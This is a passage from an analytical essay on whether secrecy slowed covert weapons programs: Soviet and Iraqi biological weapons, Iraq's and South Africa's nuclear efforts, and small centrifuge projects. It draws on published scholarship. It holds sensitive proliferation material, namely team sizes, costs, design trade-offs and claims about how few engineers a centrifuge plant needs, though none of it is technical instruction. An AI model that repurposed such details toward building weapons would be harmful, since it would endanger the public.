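The need for cover influenced who worked in the program and where. Biopreparat could not advertise for weapons specialists, so it hired biologists under a pretext and trained them in weapons work later. It placed many of them in closed cities, as the atomic project had done, and the sites were far apart. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article *Barriers to bioweapons* argues that covert programs restrict the spread of knowledge even more than other weapons programs do.

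She also thinks covert programs tend to choose loyal people over competent ones, because a single defector can ruin a program. Her clearest examples are from smaller programs in Iraq, which replaced capable scientists with government loyalists, and South Africa, where a dentist loyal to the program's head ran one of its facilities. The point applies less well to Soviet researchers. Smithson says the modern program attracted the best graduates of the country's top universities with good pay, access to special shops and interesting problems. A large state with a strong scientific tradition can apparently recruit people who are both loyal and talented.

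Fear and bad planning caused some of the damage people attribute to secrecy. Some scientists falsified results to protect themselves or their project, and others followed orders they knew would fail. Soviet factories with no secrets to protect also falsified their production figures. Secrecy probably made the problem worse in weapons research, because fewer outsiders could check claims.

### Five years at Vector

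The Soviet Union founded the Vector institute in the 1970s, and it became one of the program's core sites. Its early history is a rare documented case of weapons knowledge moving from one institute to another. Its first staff were excellent virologists from the university in nearby Novosibirsk, and a famous specialist directed the institute, but the staff had never worked on weapons. Weapons scientists from another Soviet institute trained them, but they still spent about five years doing experiments to learn the techniques. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes they would have needed much longer on their own.

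The five years that Vector's recruits needed were probably due mostly to the difficulty of the work rather than to secrecy. In the same interview, she says that an American civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a nuclear weapons physicist. That estimate comes from interviews with weapons scientists, similar to those that MacKenzie and Spinardi conducted. The American laboratories were classified but not covert, and their recruits took at least as long as Vector's.

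Veterans of the American biological program told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough about the organisms they worked with. They had started with no experienced colleagues to learn from. Vector's staff needed perhaps a quarter of that time. The ratio is rough because the two groups may have meant different things by knowing enough, but it suggests that a covert program can pass on knowledge fairly quickly when it already has experts and lets them teach. Secrecy would have done more harm if the KGB had kept the two institutes apart.

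### The American program and Aum Shinrikyo

The American program was much more open than the Soviet one, but it also disappointed its sponsors. Its offensive work began in 1943. Nolan says its scientists suffered from excessive classification in the early years but later mixed routinely with academics and other outsiders. By 1969 the program had built everything it needed for research, production and testing, but it had still not produced a weapon that suited the armed forces.

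Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the Soviet program's problems on weak management and a lack of political support. About a dozen agencies shared the decisions, officials reorganized the program several times, and projects stopped and started as funding changed. The program had no one like Groves, who defended the Manhattan Project in Washington. In a review of her book, Philip Egert points out that moving work between sites caused long delays and repeated failures in both the United States and the Soviet Union (Eden, Egert and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, 2016).

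The American program was fairly open and also struggled for 27 years, so the field itself must have been hard, and covertness can explain only part of the Soviet trouble. The Americans did reach the same level by the 1960s with far less money. That difference is evidence against the Soviet system as a whole, but it is little evidence of how hiding from a treaty affects research, because the Soviet program did not become covert until 1972.

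Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious sect that carried out a deadly chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried to make biological weapons with money but without experienced people. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, it spent six years and about $10 million on them and failed at every stage. The staff had almost no relevant training in biology. The sect also lost some of the practical knowledge it had gained when it moved the work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to suspect that American claims about how easy such weapons were to make had been a trick to waste the time of groups like his.

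The sect's failure is weak evidence of how much secrecy hinders research, since a group of novices would probably have failed even if they had worked openly. It is better evidence of how secrecy limits recruitment in an illegal group, which can't easily hire the few people who know the subject or ask them for advice without revealing what it is doing. The Soviet state could assign such people to the work.

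### How poor was the yield?

Smithson takes a much more favorable view of Soviet science, rating it as advanced and Iraq's covert program of about 500 people as "rudimentary to moderate." Western scientists who visited Biopreparat found the work appalling but still admired it. Soviet laboratories often lacked the best equipment, but their staff made up for this with ingenuity and years of patient effort. Smithson also reports that a few of the genetically altered organisms became weapons, which contradicts the claim that the last two decades produced none.

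Both sides rely heavily on sources with something to gain. Alibek and other former insiders, who supply much of Smithson's evidence, had a reason to make their old work sound impressive. American agencies thought Alibek exaggerated how much the program could make, although later visits to the plants revealed an astonishing capacity. The Russian government had a reason to play the program down because it was admitting a breach. In its official 1992 declaration, it said that poor methods and equipment had kept the program from achieving anything of military significance.

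Two political scientists in the roundtable, Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, ask how the Soviet program achieved anything if it was as badly organized as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says. Hymans suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because scientists in a sprawling organization could avoid some of Moscow's interference. If he is right, some of the divisions that kept scientists apart also shielded them from the government. Hymans contrasts this with Iraq's program, which was too small for scientists to avoid interference.

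In her reply, published with the reviews by Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that Soviet scientists were far from free, since the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives at every site. She credits the successes to a few directors and politicians who worked around the system. She also points out that South Africa's program was completely free from political control, and that its director used this freedom to enrich himself. Her answer is reasonable, but it concedes that good managers could overcome much of the harm, and the Soviet program was large enough to have some good managers.

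Secrecy was also far from the only obstacle for the Soviets. Stalin's purges killed many of the early researchers. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's support, then suppressed genetics for decades, which damaged all of Soviet biology. These disasters could easily explain the lost head start. Officials approved the plan for the later work on genetic engineering in 1975, and budget cuts nearly stopped it in 1991, so the scientists had about 16 years in a new field. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself notes that drug companies sometimes spend 15 years on a product that fails.

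Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Smithson may disagree less than they seem to, since a wasteful program can still lead the world if it is very large and its strongest competitor has ended its own program. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds the Soviet results poor compared with the budget and the original plan, while Smithson finds them impressive compared with what other countries had done.

### Passing a rival that had stopped

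The Soviet Union and the United States were roughly level in the 1960s. The United States then stopped all offensive work, so the Soviet Union did not need to be efficient to take the lead. If secrecy and bad management had cut its speed to a fifth of what an open, well-run program could have managed, twenty years of covert work would still have equaled four years of open work. The Soviet lead would have grown more slowly, but it would have kept growing for as long as the cheating lasted.

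Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history, arguing that even without inspections, the convention hurt the programs that survived it by forcing them underground and into bad ways of organizing research. The argument is plausible, and it probably applies even more strongly to small states, which have fewer experts to spread across compartments. But for the Soviet Union, the effect was too weak to keep the two sides level. The program grew after 1972, and Moscow was attracted to a cheap weapon that would come as a surprise.

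A lead in biological weapons may not have been worth much. The Soviet Union never used them in a war with the West, and the United States still had its nuclear arsenal to deter an attack. Even if the American government had known the full extent of the Soviet program in 1975, it might still have chosen not to restart its own. The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the cheating, but for these reasons the failure did not cause a disaster. An agreement would be more fragile if a lead of a few years could decide a conflict.

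A weapon that falls short of military standards can also be very dangerous. Hymans observes that the 1979 leak, which happened when the program was still years from meeting its own goals, might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown toward the city center. For a rival, the relevant delay is the time until the cheater has something harmful, which may be much shorter than the time until it has what it planned.

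The program continued for some time after its discovery. After Pasechnik's defection, Mikhail Gorbachev approved the foreign visits and separately ordered weapons work to resume afterward. Smithson thinks Britain and the United States never applied enough pressure to force the program to close. The Soviet economy and then the Soviet state collapsed, and Yeltsin cut the budget. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the old capability Russia has dismantled.

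The United States had also lost some of its ability to recognize cheating. When Alibek described the program's most advanced work to American officials in 1992, one of their leading scientific experts dismissed part of it as fantasy. The officials began to accept his account only after a veteran of the old American program joined the interviews. Serguei Popov, another senior scientist who moved to the United States, waited eight years before American intelligence officers questioned him, and they asked very little about his own work.

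## Iraq's hidden weapons programs

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons program for almost a decade while inspectors checked its declared nuclear sites. It had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, so it could not lawfully build a bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored its reactors and fuel. The Soviet biological program faced no foreign inspectors until 1991, near its end, and could draw on a large scientific community that Iraq lacked.

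When an American-led coalition went to war with Iraq in January 1991 over its invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's nuclear program had thousands of staff but far too little material for a bomb. A much smaller biological program had filled some crude weapons.

### The strike on Osirak

In 1976 Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France. Israel bombed the reactor on June 7, 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating, because Israeli leaders expected Iraq to use it to make plutonium for weapons.

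The reactor would have been an awkward way to get a bomb. IAEA inspectors would have visited it, and France had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected misuse, according to USC Dornsife. Iraq was also interested in weapons but had done little organized work on them. Saddam Hussein had jailed or dismissed many of the people involved, and his best nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was under house arrest for objecting to a colleague's imprisonment.

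After the strike on Osirak, Saddam released Jafar and put him in charge. In September 1981 Iraq set up a separate secret program with its own staff and money. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

Jafar later told inspectors that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the attack. He had a reason to say so, since Iraq still maintained that Osirak had been peaceful. Iraqi scientists had also begun looking into enrichment before the attack, but the effort clearly grew afterward. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, reported in *Nuclear* that the enrichment office had at most several hundred staff in 1982 and that the whole program had several thousand by early 1991.

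The budget is less certain. Albright (1997), in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, puts the cost of enrichment at more than $1 billion. The political scientist Dan Reiter, quoted in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), says the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. His staff figure is plausible, because the CIA thought Iraq still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians in 1993, but the $10 billion looks too high.

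Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor is a poor test of how secrecy affects productivity. It pushed Iraq's nuclear work from a declared site into hidden ones, but money, staff and political backing all rose at the same time, and Iraq hardly had a weapons program before 1981 to compare with the later one.

### Choices made in hiding

Iraq first tried to replace the reactor, but nobody would sell it one. It then turned mainly to enriching uranium. In a 1981 review, its scientists ranked electromagnetic separation first. Oak Ridge had used this method in the 1940s, when its enormous magnets broke down, and the United States had since declassified much of the technology. The Iraqis liked it because the open literature described it well, they could build the main equipment themselves, and export control lists did not cover the main parts. They knew it was expensive, needed a lot of labor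 and would take years to develop.

A shortage of skills and suppliers probably explains Iraq's choice of magnets to enrich uranium better than secrecy does. The reviewers thought that gas centrifuges, a more modern method, were too difficult for Iraq at the time. Buying uncontrolled parts attracts little attention, but the magnets were still a strange choice for a program whose main aim was to stay hidden. The main plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, covered about 800,000 square meters and needed so much electricity that the builders buried its power lines to disguise its consumption.

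In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to construct the buildings for its enrichment plant at Tarmiya for about $110 million, and set aside another $55 million for chemical and electrical facilities. Later that year it decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad, so that one plant might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other. It used only Iraqi contractors for the copy. When the Gulf War began, the second plant was 80 to 90% built and contained no enrichment machines.

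If Ash Sharqat cost about as much as Tarmiya, the plant it copied, it used up roughly a sixth of a billion-dollar enrichment budget. Only part of that money went toward insurance, because Iraq also meant the second plant to add to production. The duplication seems to have added expense more than delay. By early 1990, Iraq had decided to equip Tarmiya fully before starting on Ash Sharqat. Ash Sharqat was remote and short of housing, and even Tarmiya did not have enough trained people.

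Saddam also forbade seeking help from abroad, presumably to avoid exposure. His son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's military industries, ignored the rule. Kamel's ministry already bought conventional weapons through German businessmen, who introduced his centrifuge team to German experts. In August 1988 German engineers brought centrifuge designs to Baghdad, which the team copied at once. The Iraq Survey Group says the team's progress had otherwise been slow, and Albright considers the foreign help key to the steady progress that followed. By early 1991 the team had one machine running on a test stand but was still a few years from having a working plant.

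The best evidence that secrecy slowed the nuclear program is that work sped up when Kamel broke a rule that was probably meant to protect the secret. The rule can't have directly delayed this team by much more than a year, because the team only began work on centrifuges in August 1987. But it could have delayed the program by several years if Iraq would otherwise have hired Germans in 1981 and started with centrifuges. Breaking the rule also made the program easier to detect, because Kamel's purchases were so blatant that foreign governments had begun to notice by the end of the decade.

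Iraq's nuclear scientists also worked in separate groups, but mostly not for security reasons. The centrifuge team started at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research center, and moved to a new site on the edge of Baghdad in 1987. Many inspectors attributed the move to a personal conflict between Jafar and the team's leader, Mahdi Obeidi. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the program, said that Obeidi had boasted to Kamel of a result he could not deliver and then blamed Jafar for not supporting him. The two groups ended up with separate management, money and files. This separation gave Iraq some of the protection that compartmentalization is supposed to provide. The IAEA (1997) reported that a large cache of nuclear documents inspectors found in 1991 held nothing about centrifuges.

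Iraq hid the program well. Some of the magnet machines ran at Tuwaitha, the center where the IAEA monitored Iraq's reactor fuel. Hymans's book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* reports that the agency's head of safeguards called Iraq's compliance "exemplary" shortly before the program was exposed. The book also quotes a finding that American intelligence had been unaware of more than half of Iraq's major nuclear weapons installations.

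### How far it got

In 1988, Iraq planned to have its first weapon by the summer of 1991. Tarmiya was to hold 90 machines, 70 of them large, and produce about 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Iraq was due to have 24 large machines installed by December 1990 but had installed eight, which produced about 5% of their intended output in their best month.

In total, the magnets had produced about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb. It contained roughly 70 grams of uranium-235, or half a percent of the amount in the 15 kilograms Iraq was aiming for. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material by any method. Hamza said that Jafar's group had produced its few grams of highly enriched uranium in 1989 as a trick to quiet its critics. The production records fit his story, since they show a brief burst that year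 and nothing afterward. (The Iraq Survey Group refers to only "micrograms" of enriched uranium at Tarmiya, which does not match the larger amounts Iraq declared.)

Albright thinks Iraq could not have made its first 15 kilograms before mid-1993, or 1992 if it had fed the machines partly enriched uranium. He adds at least a year or two for the technical problems. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published by War on the Rocks, Braut-Hegghammer also says that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

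In August 1990, two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Kamel launched a crash program to make a single bomb within six months. As a shortcut, it would use highly enriched fuel from Iraq's research reactors, which the IAEA was monitoring. By January the work was several months behind. Albright judges that Iraq would probably not have finished an explosive device before the summer or the end of 1991, and a warhead that fit on a missile would have taken much longer.

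Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, called the program a "spectacular failure" and one of the most expensive efforts ever for the amount of material produced. Iraq spent a billion dollars to produce 1.3 kilograms, or about $770,000 a gram. That figure is a little unfair, because most of the money presumably went into plants that had barely started up. The Manhattan Project would have looked just as wasteful in 1944. But Iraq had been working on the program for nine years, and Oak Ridge had used the same basic method to produce a bomb's worth of uranium within about three years.

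### The argument over causes

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, blames the nuclear program's delays on a weak state. Saddam had kept power by setting up competing agencies, which made his officials hard to supervise. In 1985 the program's leaders promised him a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. They argued about it for hours in a meeting that senior participants remembered as the program's most stressful, and one of them asked whether anyone would tell Saddam. Nobody did, according to an excerpt from Braut-Hegghammer's book in The Page 99 Test (2016). When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed an agency that Kamel led, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge.

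Secrecy surely made it easier to mislead Saddam, who knew nothing about nuclear science and had few outsiders he could ask. To show that secrecy was the cause, a historian would have to compare the weapons programs with large Iraqi projects that were not secret, such as refineries and power stations. If managers there reported progress honestly, secrecy was the likely cause, but if they also hid delays, the problem was how Saddam governed. Braut-Hegghammer's comparison with Libya suggests that the state was the problem, because even the telephones and photocopiers in Libya's nuclear program did not work, which secrecy does not explain.

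Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, puts more of the blame on Kamel. Hymans (2012) argues in *Botching the Bomb* that nuclear work depends on committed scientists who cooperate freely, and that leaders who rule by greed and fear destroy this professional culture. Kamel set rival teams against each other and made them repeat work that others had finished. In 1987 he asked Obeidi how long it would take to get a first centrifuge running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, an expensive part cracked on its first test.

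Hymans is convincing about the damage fear can do, but Kamel's management can't explain the early delays. Jafar's team did not separate any uranium until January 1986, and Kamel did not control the magnet program until November 1988. Iraq was still installing magnet machines at Tarmiya in 1990, even though a Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book says that Kamel abruptly dropped the magnets in favor of centrifuges. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the program was finally making some progress after the reorganization, and she notes that Kamel never carried out his threat to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays. Kamel probably made a slow program more wasteful, and his foreign purchases may have made part of it faster.

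Secrecy might matter most to Hymans's argument as an explanation for the repeated work, which he attributes to Kamel's taste for competition. Secrecy would be to blame if the files showed that a security officer had refused one team's request for another's results.

Other analysts credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its accompanying export controls. Hymans calls this the most credible of the conventional explanations but replies that the controls became formidable only in the 1990s, when nuclear programs worldwide had been slowing for at least 20 years. His reply is good for the worldwide trend but weaker for Iraq, because even the leaky controls of the 1980s influenced which method Iraq chose. Iraq also failed to find a seller of the partly enriched uranium that would have greatly increased Tarmiya's output.

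Iraq's orders could help separate the effects of export controls from those of secrecy. Orders that suppliers refused would suggest that isolation held the programs back, while orders that Iraq delayed or never placed for fear of being noticed would suggest that secrecy did. Saddam's rule against foreign help was probably an effect of secrecy. The failed attempts to buy a reactor and enriched uranium seem more like effects of isolation.

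The machines' daily problems had more ordinary causes. Key components kept failing, and workshops had made others badly. An open program with the same engineers and suppliers would have had most of the same problems, though it could have asked more people for advice.

### The biological program

Iraq's biological program had some of the same leaders and was at least as secret, but needed far fewer people and much less equipment. It is therefore a rough test of whether secrecy and bad management were enough to make an Iraqi weapons program fail.

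Iraq restarted the program in 1983, after an earlier attempt had faded in the late 1970s. The program employed about 500 people. Kamel played a large part in running it and chose which weapons to make. By the mid-1980s, Smithson writes, loyalty to the ruling party counted for more in hiring than good grades or technical skill. Buyers used cover stories, such as ordering supplies in the name of the health ministry. When Iraq could not buy large production equipment abroad, it moved machinery from civilian plants to Al Hakam, a factory it had built quickly in 1988.

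By January 1991, less than eight years after the restart, Iraq had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The program ran under the same kind of regime and, for part of the time, the same boss. Secrecy, fear and political hiring were evidently not enough to stop a program with modest needs.

The weapons, however, were designed in a way that would probably have destroyed much of their contents or spread them badly, and inspectors later concluded that Iraq was years from solving the problem. The commander of Iraq's missile force saw them as weapons of terror with no military use. Kamel had ordered the work rushed in 1990, so they show what Iraq could put together in a few months before a war.

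Differences between the two weapons also explain much of the contrast with the nuclear program. A biological program can start with ordinary laboratory and factory equipment, whereas a nuclear bomb needs an industrial plant that runs reliably for months. Iraq could hide a small workforce and cover its purchases with plausible stories. Those methods work less well for a project that needs thousands of trained people and enormous amounts of electricity, so secrecy may reduce productivity more as a program grows.

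### After 1991

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, hiding its weapons programs became much harder. The UN had already imposed a trade embargo after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In April 1991 the Security Council also required Iraq to declare its weapons programs and accept inspections almost anywhere. Before the war, the IAEA had mainly checked what Iraq chose to declare.

Iraq tried to hide the nuclear program anyway. Its first declarations left out the enrichment plants and the weapons design center. Staff moved equipment between sites and buried some of it. After inspectors tracked down some of the magnet equipment that summer, Iraq admitted on July 7 to a large enrichment program. In September inspectors found the cache of documents. Iraqi officials took most of the documents back by force and kept them for about six hours. They removed the files on weapons design but missed some that proved what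 the design center was for.

Iraq hid other parts for longer. It concealed the crash program and the true site of its centrifuge work until Kamel defected to Jordan in August 1995, then handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents. It also hid its smaller biological program until 1995, passing off the Al Hakam plant as a civilian factory. Inspectors forced Iraq to admit that year that it had made biological weapons agents, and they had the factory destroyed the next year.

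By the end of 1992, the IAEA had finished most of its demolition work, which eventually covered more than 50,000 square meters of buildings. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and never made a concerted effort to restart it, because he cared more about getting sanctions lifted. He still wanted to keep the expertise. The government found related jobs for many of the scientists, forbade them to quit or leave the country, and later raised their pay. Their knowledge decayed anyway, as one would expect of skills that need practice.

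Iraq stopped its nuclear program instead of continuing it slowly, so the years after 1991 can't show how much inspections slow a covert program. They suggest that intrusive inspections and sanctions together can make a government give up a large program. Small projects would have been harder to catch. According to Albright, the IAEA did not design its long-term monitoring to find theoretical studies, small laboratory experiments or a single prototype centrifuge.

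Iraq kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections after it had little left to hide. Coe and Vaynman explain that Saddam's government expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. Outsiders could not tell whether Iraq was acting out of this fear or hiding weapons. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, and before the 2003 invasion it wrongly concluded that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programs.

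## South Africa and the other states that hid nuclear programs

Ten states have tried to build nuclear weapons in secret, and only South Africa succeeded. This count comes from Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, as reported in a review of the same title (Switzer, 2024). Most of the other nine were forced to stop, so the low success rate does not by itself show that secrecy ruined their programs.

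*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) distinguishes four strategies that states use to pursue the bomb. Sprinters build as fast as they can because they are too large or advanced for anyone to stop. Sheltered pursuers are weaker states with a powerful patron that tolerates the program. Hiders have no such patron and conceal the work because they expect an attack or severe sanctions if others find it. Hedgers develop some of the technology but stop short of a bomb.

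According to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, 19 countries have tried to build the bomb and 10 have succeeded. Six of the 10 were sprinters (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India) and three were sheltered (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea). All nine countries that did not hide their programs therefore succeeded, compared with one of the 10 that did.

That gap reflects the kinds of states that hide their programs as much as the effects of hiding. In Narang's theory, a state hides its program because a stronger state could stop it, so hiders tend to be already small, poor or without allies. The categories also depend partly on the outcome, since a program no longer counts as sheltered if its patron shuts it down. Switzer finds some of the logic circular and considers the theory a useful rule of thumb rather than a testable model.

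### How the attempts ended

Narang's hiders include the seven states below. The dates are approximate, because governments rarely announce the start of a secret program.

| State | Secret weapons effort | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Early to mid-1970s | American pressure |
| Taiwan | Late 1960s to 1988 | American pressure, finally after a senior scientist defected |
| South Africa | 1974 to 1989 | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |
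| Iraq | 1981 to 1991 | War and inspections |
| Libya | About 1970 to 2003 | Gave up under pressure, after the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts |
| Iran | Mid-1980s to 2003 | Exposure in 2002; Iran halted organized weapons work but kept its enrichment program |
| Syria | Early 2000s to 2007 | Israel bombed the reactor |

None of these programs ended because its scientists gave up. Syria's reactor was weeks from completion, although the country would still have had to extract plutonium and make a weapon. If an outsider stops a program in its ninth year, we learn only that it needed more than nine years, so counting it as a failure wrongly treats it as slow.

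A slow program is more likely to be discovered, but an efficient one can be unlucky too. So the count, though good evidence that hiding a program is dangerous, is poor evidence that hiding slows the work. Libya is the exception, because it made almost no progress in more than thirty years.

### South Africa's first device

South Africa had plenty of uranium, mostly a by-product of other mining. In the 1950s and 1960s it sent nuclear staff to Europe and the United States for training, and the United States supplied a research reactor. By the end of 1967 its scientists had enriched uranium in the laboratory by their own method, which spun a gas containing uranium inside small stationary tubes.

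By 1970, so many people knew about South Africa's enrichment project that the government announced it and kept only its real purpose secret, according to an account published by the Institute for Science and International Security. South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it could run the enrichment plant without inspectors. It needed to hide only the weapons work, which was much smaller.

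People disagree about when that work became a weapons program. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites American intelligence dating the start to 1973, while F. W. de Klerk, the last apartheid president, dated the decision to 1974. Stumpf (1995), who ran the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, maintained that the aim was peaceful until about 1977, and that officially the work was meant to develop explosives for mining and construction. A reasonable starting date is 1974, when the prime minister approved both a nuclear explosive and an underground test site. The first device with a uranium core was ready about five years later, in November 1979.

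Very few people designed South Africa's bomb. The official thought to have led the program said that only three engineers worked on the early ballistics and theory. The designers chose a gun-type device, which fires one piece of uranium into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did.

South Africa's scientists had a complete device except for its core by mid-1977, but the enrichment plant did not produce enough highly enriched uranium for a core until the second half of 1979. Secrecy among the designers therefore can't have delayed the first device much. In August 1979 the plant had an accident that could also have happened in an open program. A chemical reaction ruined a large amount of gas, and the plant produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981.

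South Africa's program was also less well hidden than Narang's count implies. In August 1977 the Soviet Union and then the United States detected preparations at the test site in the Kalahari Desert. Western governments pressed South Africa to stop, and it abandoned the site. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo that November, as the Nuclear Museum notes, but the weapons work continued. A South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union later said that in 1976 Moscow had raised the option of striking the enrichment plant and Washington had rejected it. If he was right, American opposition was part of the reason the plant was not attacked, as Syria's reactor was.

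### The slow years at Circle

The discovery embarrassed the government, which blamed the civilian scientists' poor security and gave the weapons work to Armscor, the state arms manufacturer. Armscor built a plant called Circle inside a vehicle-testing ground, with a sign that read only "Workshop." An earth bank hid the building from a nearby road, and managers refused to put advanced communications equipment on the roof in case it attracted attention. Uranium was moved at night, and only native-born citizens with no other nationality could get clearance.

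In the early 1980s Circle employed about 100 people, about 20 of whom built the devices. By 1989 it employed 300. Circle's yearly budget rose from about 10 million rand to between 20 and 25 million (roughly $6 million to $7 million at the 1994 exchange rate). Stumpf puts the cost of the whole program at less than 680 million rand (about $200 million) over ten years. Nine years at Circle's highest budget would come to only a third of that, so most of the money presumably went to enriching uranium.

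Circle finished its first device in 1982 but took more than five years to produce one that met its own standards. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, attributes the delay to a serious safety defect that engineers found in a dummy test around 1982. He writes that the plant completed no devices between 1982 and 1988, but Stumpf describes an orderly pace of slightly less than one a year. Kelley was the only member of the 1993 inspection team with clearance to examine the designs. The Institute's account supports him on the main point, dating the first fully qualified weapon to August 1987.

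Secrecy probably contributed to the delay. Armscor told the Institute that the redesign took years because the specifications were very strict and secrecy forced Circle to make many parts itself. Kelley adds that the program shut the original scientists out of Circle, whose engineers did not understand physics. Some of those scientists lost interest in classified work that offered no career. But the defect was mechanical, which was the engineers' specialty, so more physicists might not have fixed it sooner.

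Circle also had little reason to hurry. The government wanted the bombs as a political bluff. If an invasion threatened, the government would reveal them to Western governments, which might then intervene. Kelley takes the long repair as a sign that the weapons did not matter to South Africa's war in Angola. Nobody has worked out how much secrecy, the specifications and indifference each contributed to the delay.

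The delay had little effect on the final number of weapons. The enrichment plant produced about 400 kilograms of sufficiently enriched uranium in its lifetime, and each device needed about 55, so there was enough for seven. Uranium accumulated while the engineers worked on the defect, and Circle built most of its weapons soon afterward.

Secrecy may have hurt South Africa's program more through the choice of a gun-type bomb. An implosion bomb, which squeezes the uranium with explosives, would have needed about half as much uranium, so the same stock could have supplied 14 weapons. But Armscor thought an implosion design would need a large explosive test with a core of natural uranium, which might reveal the program. A closed chamber big enough to hide the test would have cost about 12 million rand, more than Circle's annual budget in the early 1980s. Secrecy accounts for at most the loss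 of half the possible arsenal, because the gun design was also simpler and the government wanted only a few bombs.

Sanctions also kept South Africa from buying a seal for the rotating shafts in its enrichment plant, so its engineers had to invent one. A country with fewer engineers might not have managed this. South Africa bought machine tools and furnaces through clandestine networks, though most of these goods were not on nuclear export control lists. France sold it small amounts of uranium gas without requiring inspections. According to the Institute's account, the need for secrecy kept the program from relying on outside help as much as one might expect, so secrecy caused some of its isolation.

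### Small teams and centrifuges

South Africa's enrichment method used much more energy than a gas centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it in a fast rotor. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014), a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, and that a secret program is extremely hard to detect.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an expert as saying that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports the same expert's finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Australia's program, for example, had three to six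 researchers in its first three years.

Kemp's most striking case comes from the United States, where in 1960 the government asked Union Carbide to find out how easily others could copy a simple centrifuge design from the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a team of no more than 15 people learned to make all the parts and ran a set of linked centrifuges within 15 months.

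If 15 people can do the work, a covert program does not need to compartmentalize them. They can share one building and tell each other everything, so Kemp's evidence is a good reason to doubt that secrecy always slows research a lot.

This is weaker evidence of how much hiding reduces productivity, because most of these teams were not hiding from punishment. The Union Carbide group had the support of the American nuclear industry and could buy what it liked. Running a few linked machines is also much easier than producing bomb material. In 1964, after the experiment, the company estimated that an advanced industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant, or five if it knew something of American developments. A less industrialized country, such as Israel or Brazil, would need about nine years, or seven with that knowledge. These were forecasts, but they imply that access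 to others' knowledge would save two or three years.

Iraq, Libya and Iran all failed to build a bomb in secret using centrifuges, which is odd if the technology is so easy. Kemp thinks the remaining obstacle is knowing how to run a research program. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions.

Foreign help may also have slowed these programs. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It spread through A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who stole plans from a European enrichment company in the 1970s and later sold centrifuges abroad. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that these sales slowed the buyers down.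 The company had already abandoned the stolen design, and the plans were incomplete. Pakistan dropped its own simpler machine to pursue this design. Kemp, cited by Montgomery, estimates that Pakistan then took six years to complete its centrifuge design, compared with an average of two for countries that developed a basic machine themselves.

Bad plans do not explain the whole difference, because Pakistan's centrifuge was more complicated than a basic one. But Libya and Iran inherited the same difficult design, and some of their parts were second-hand or broken. Khan said that the two countries lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how.

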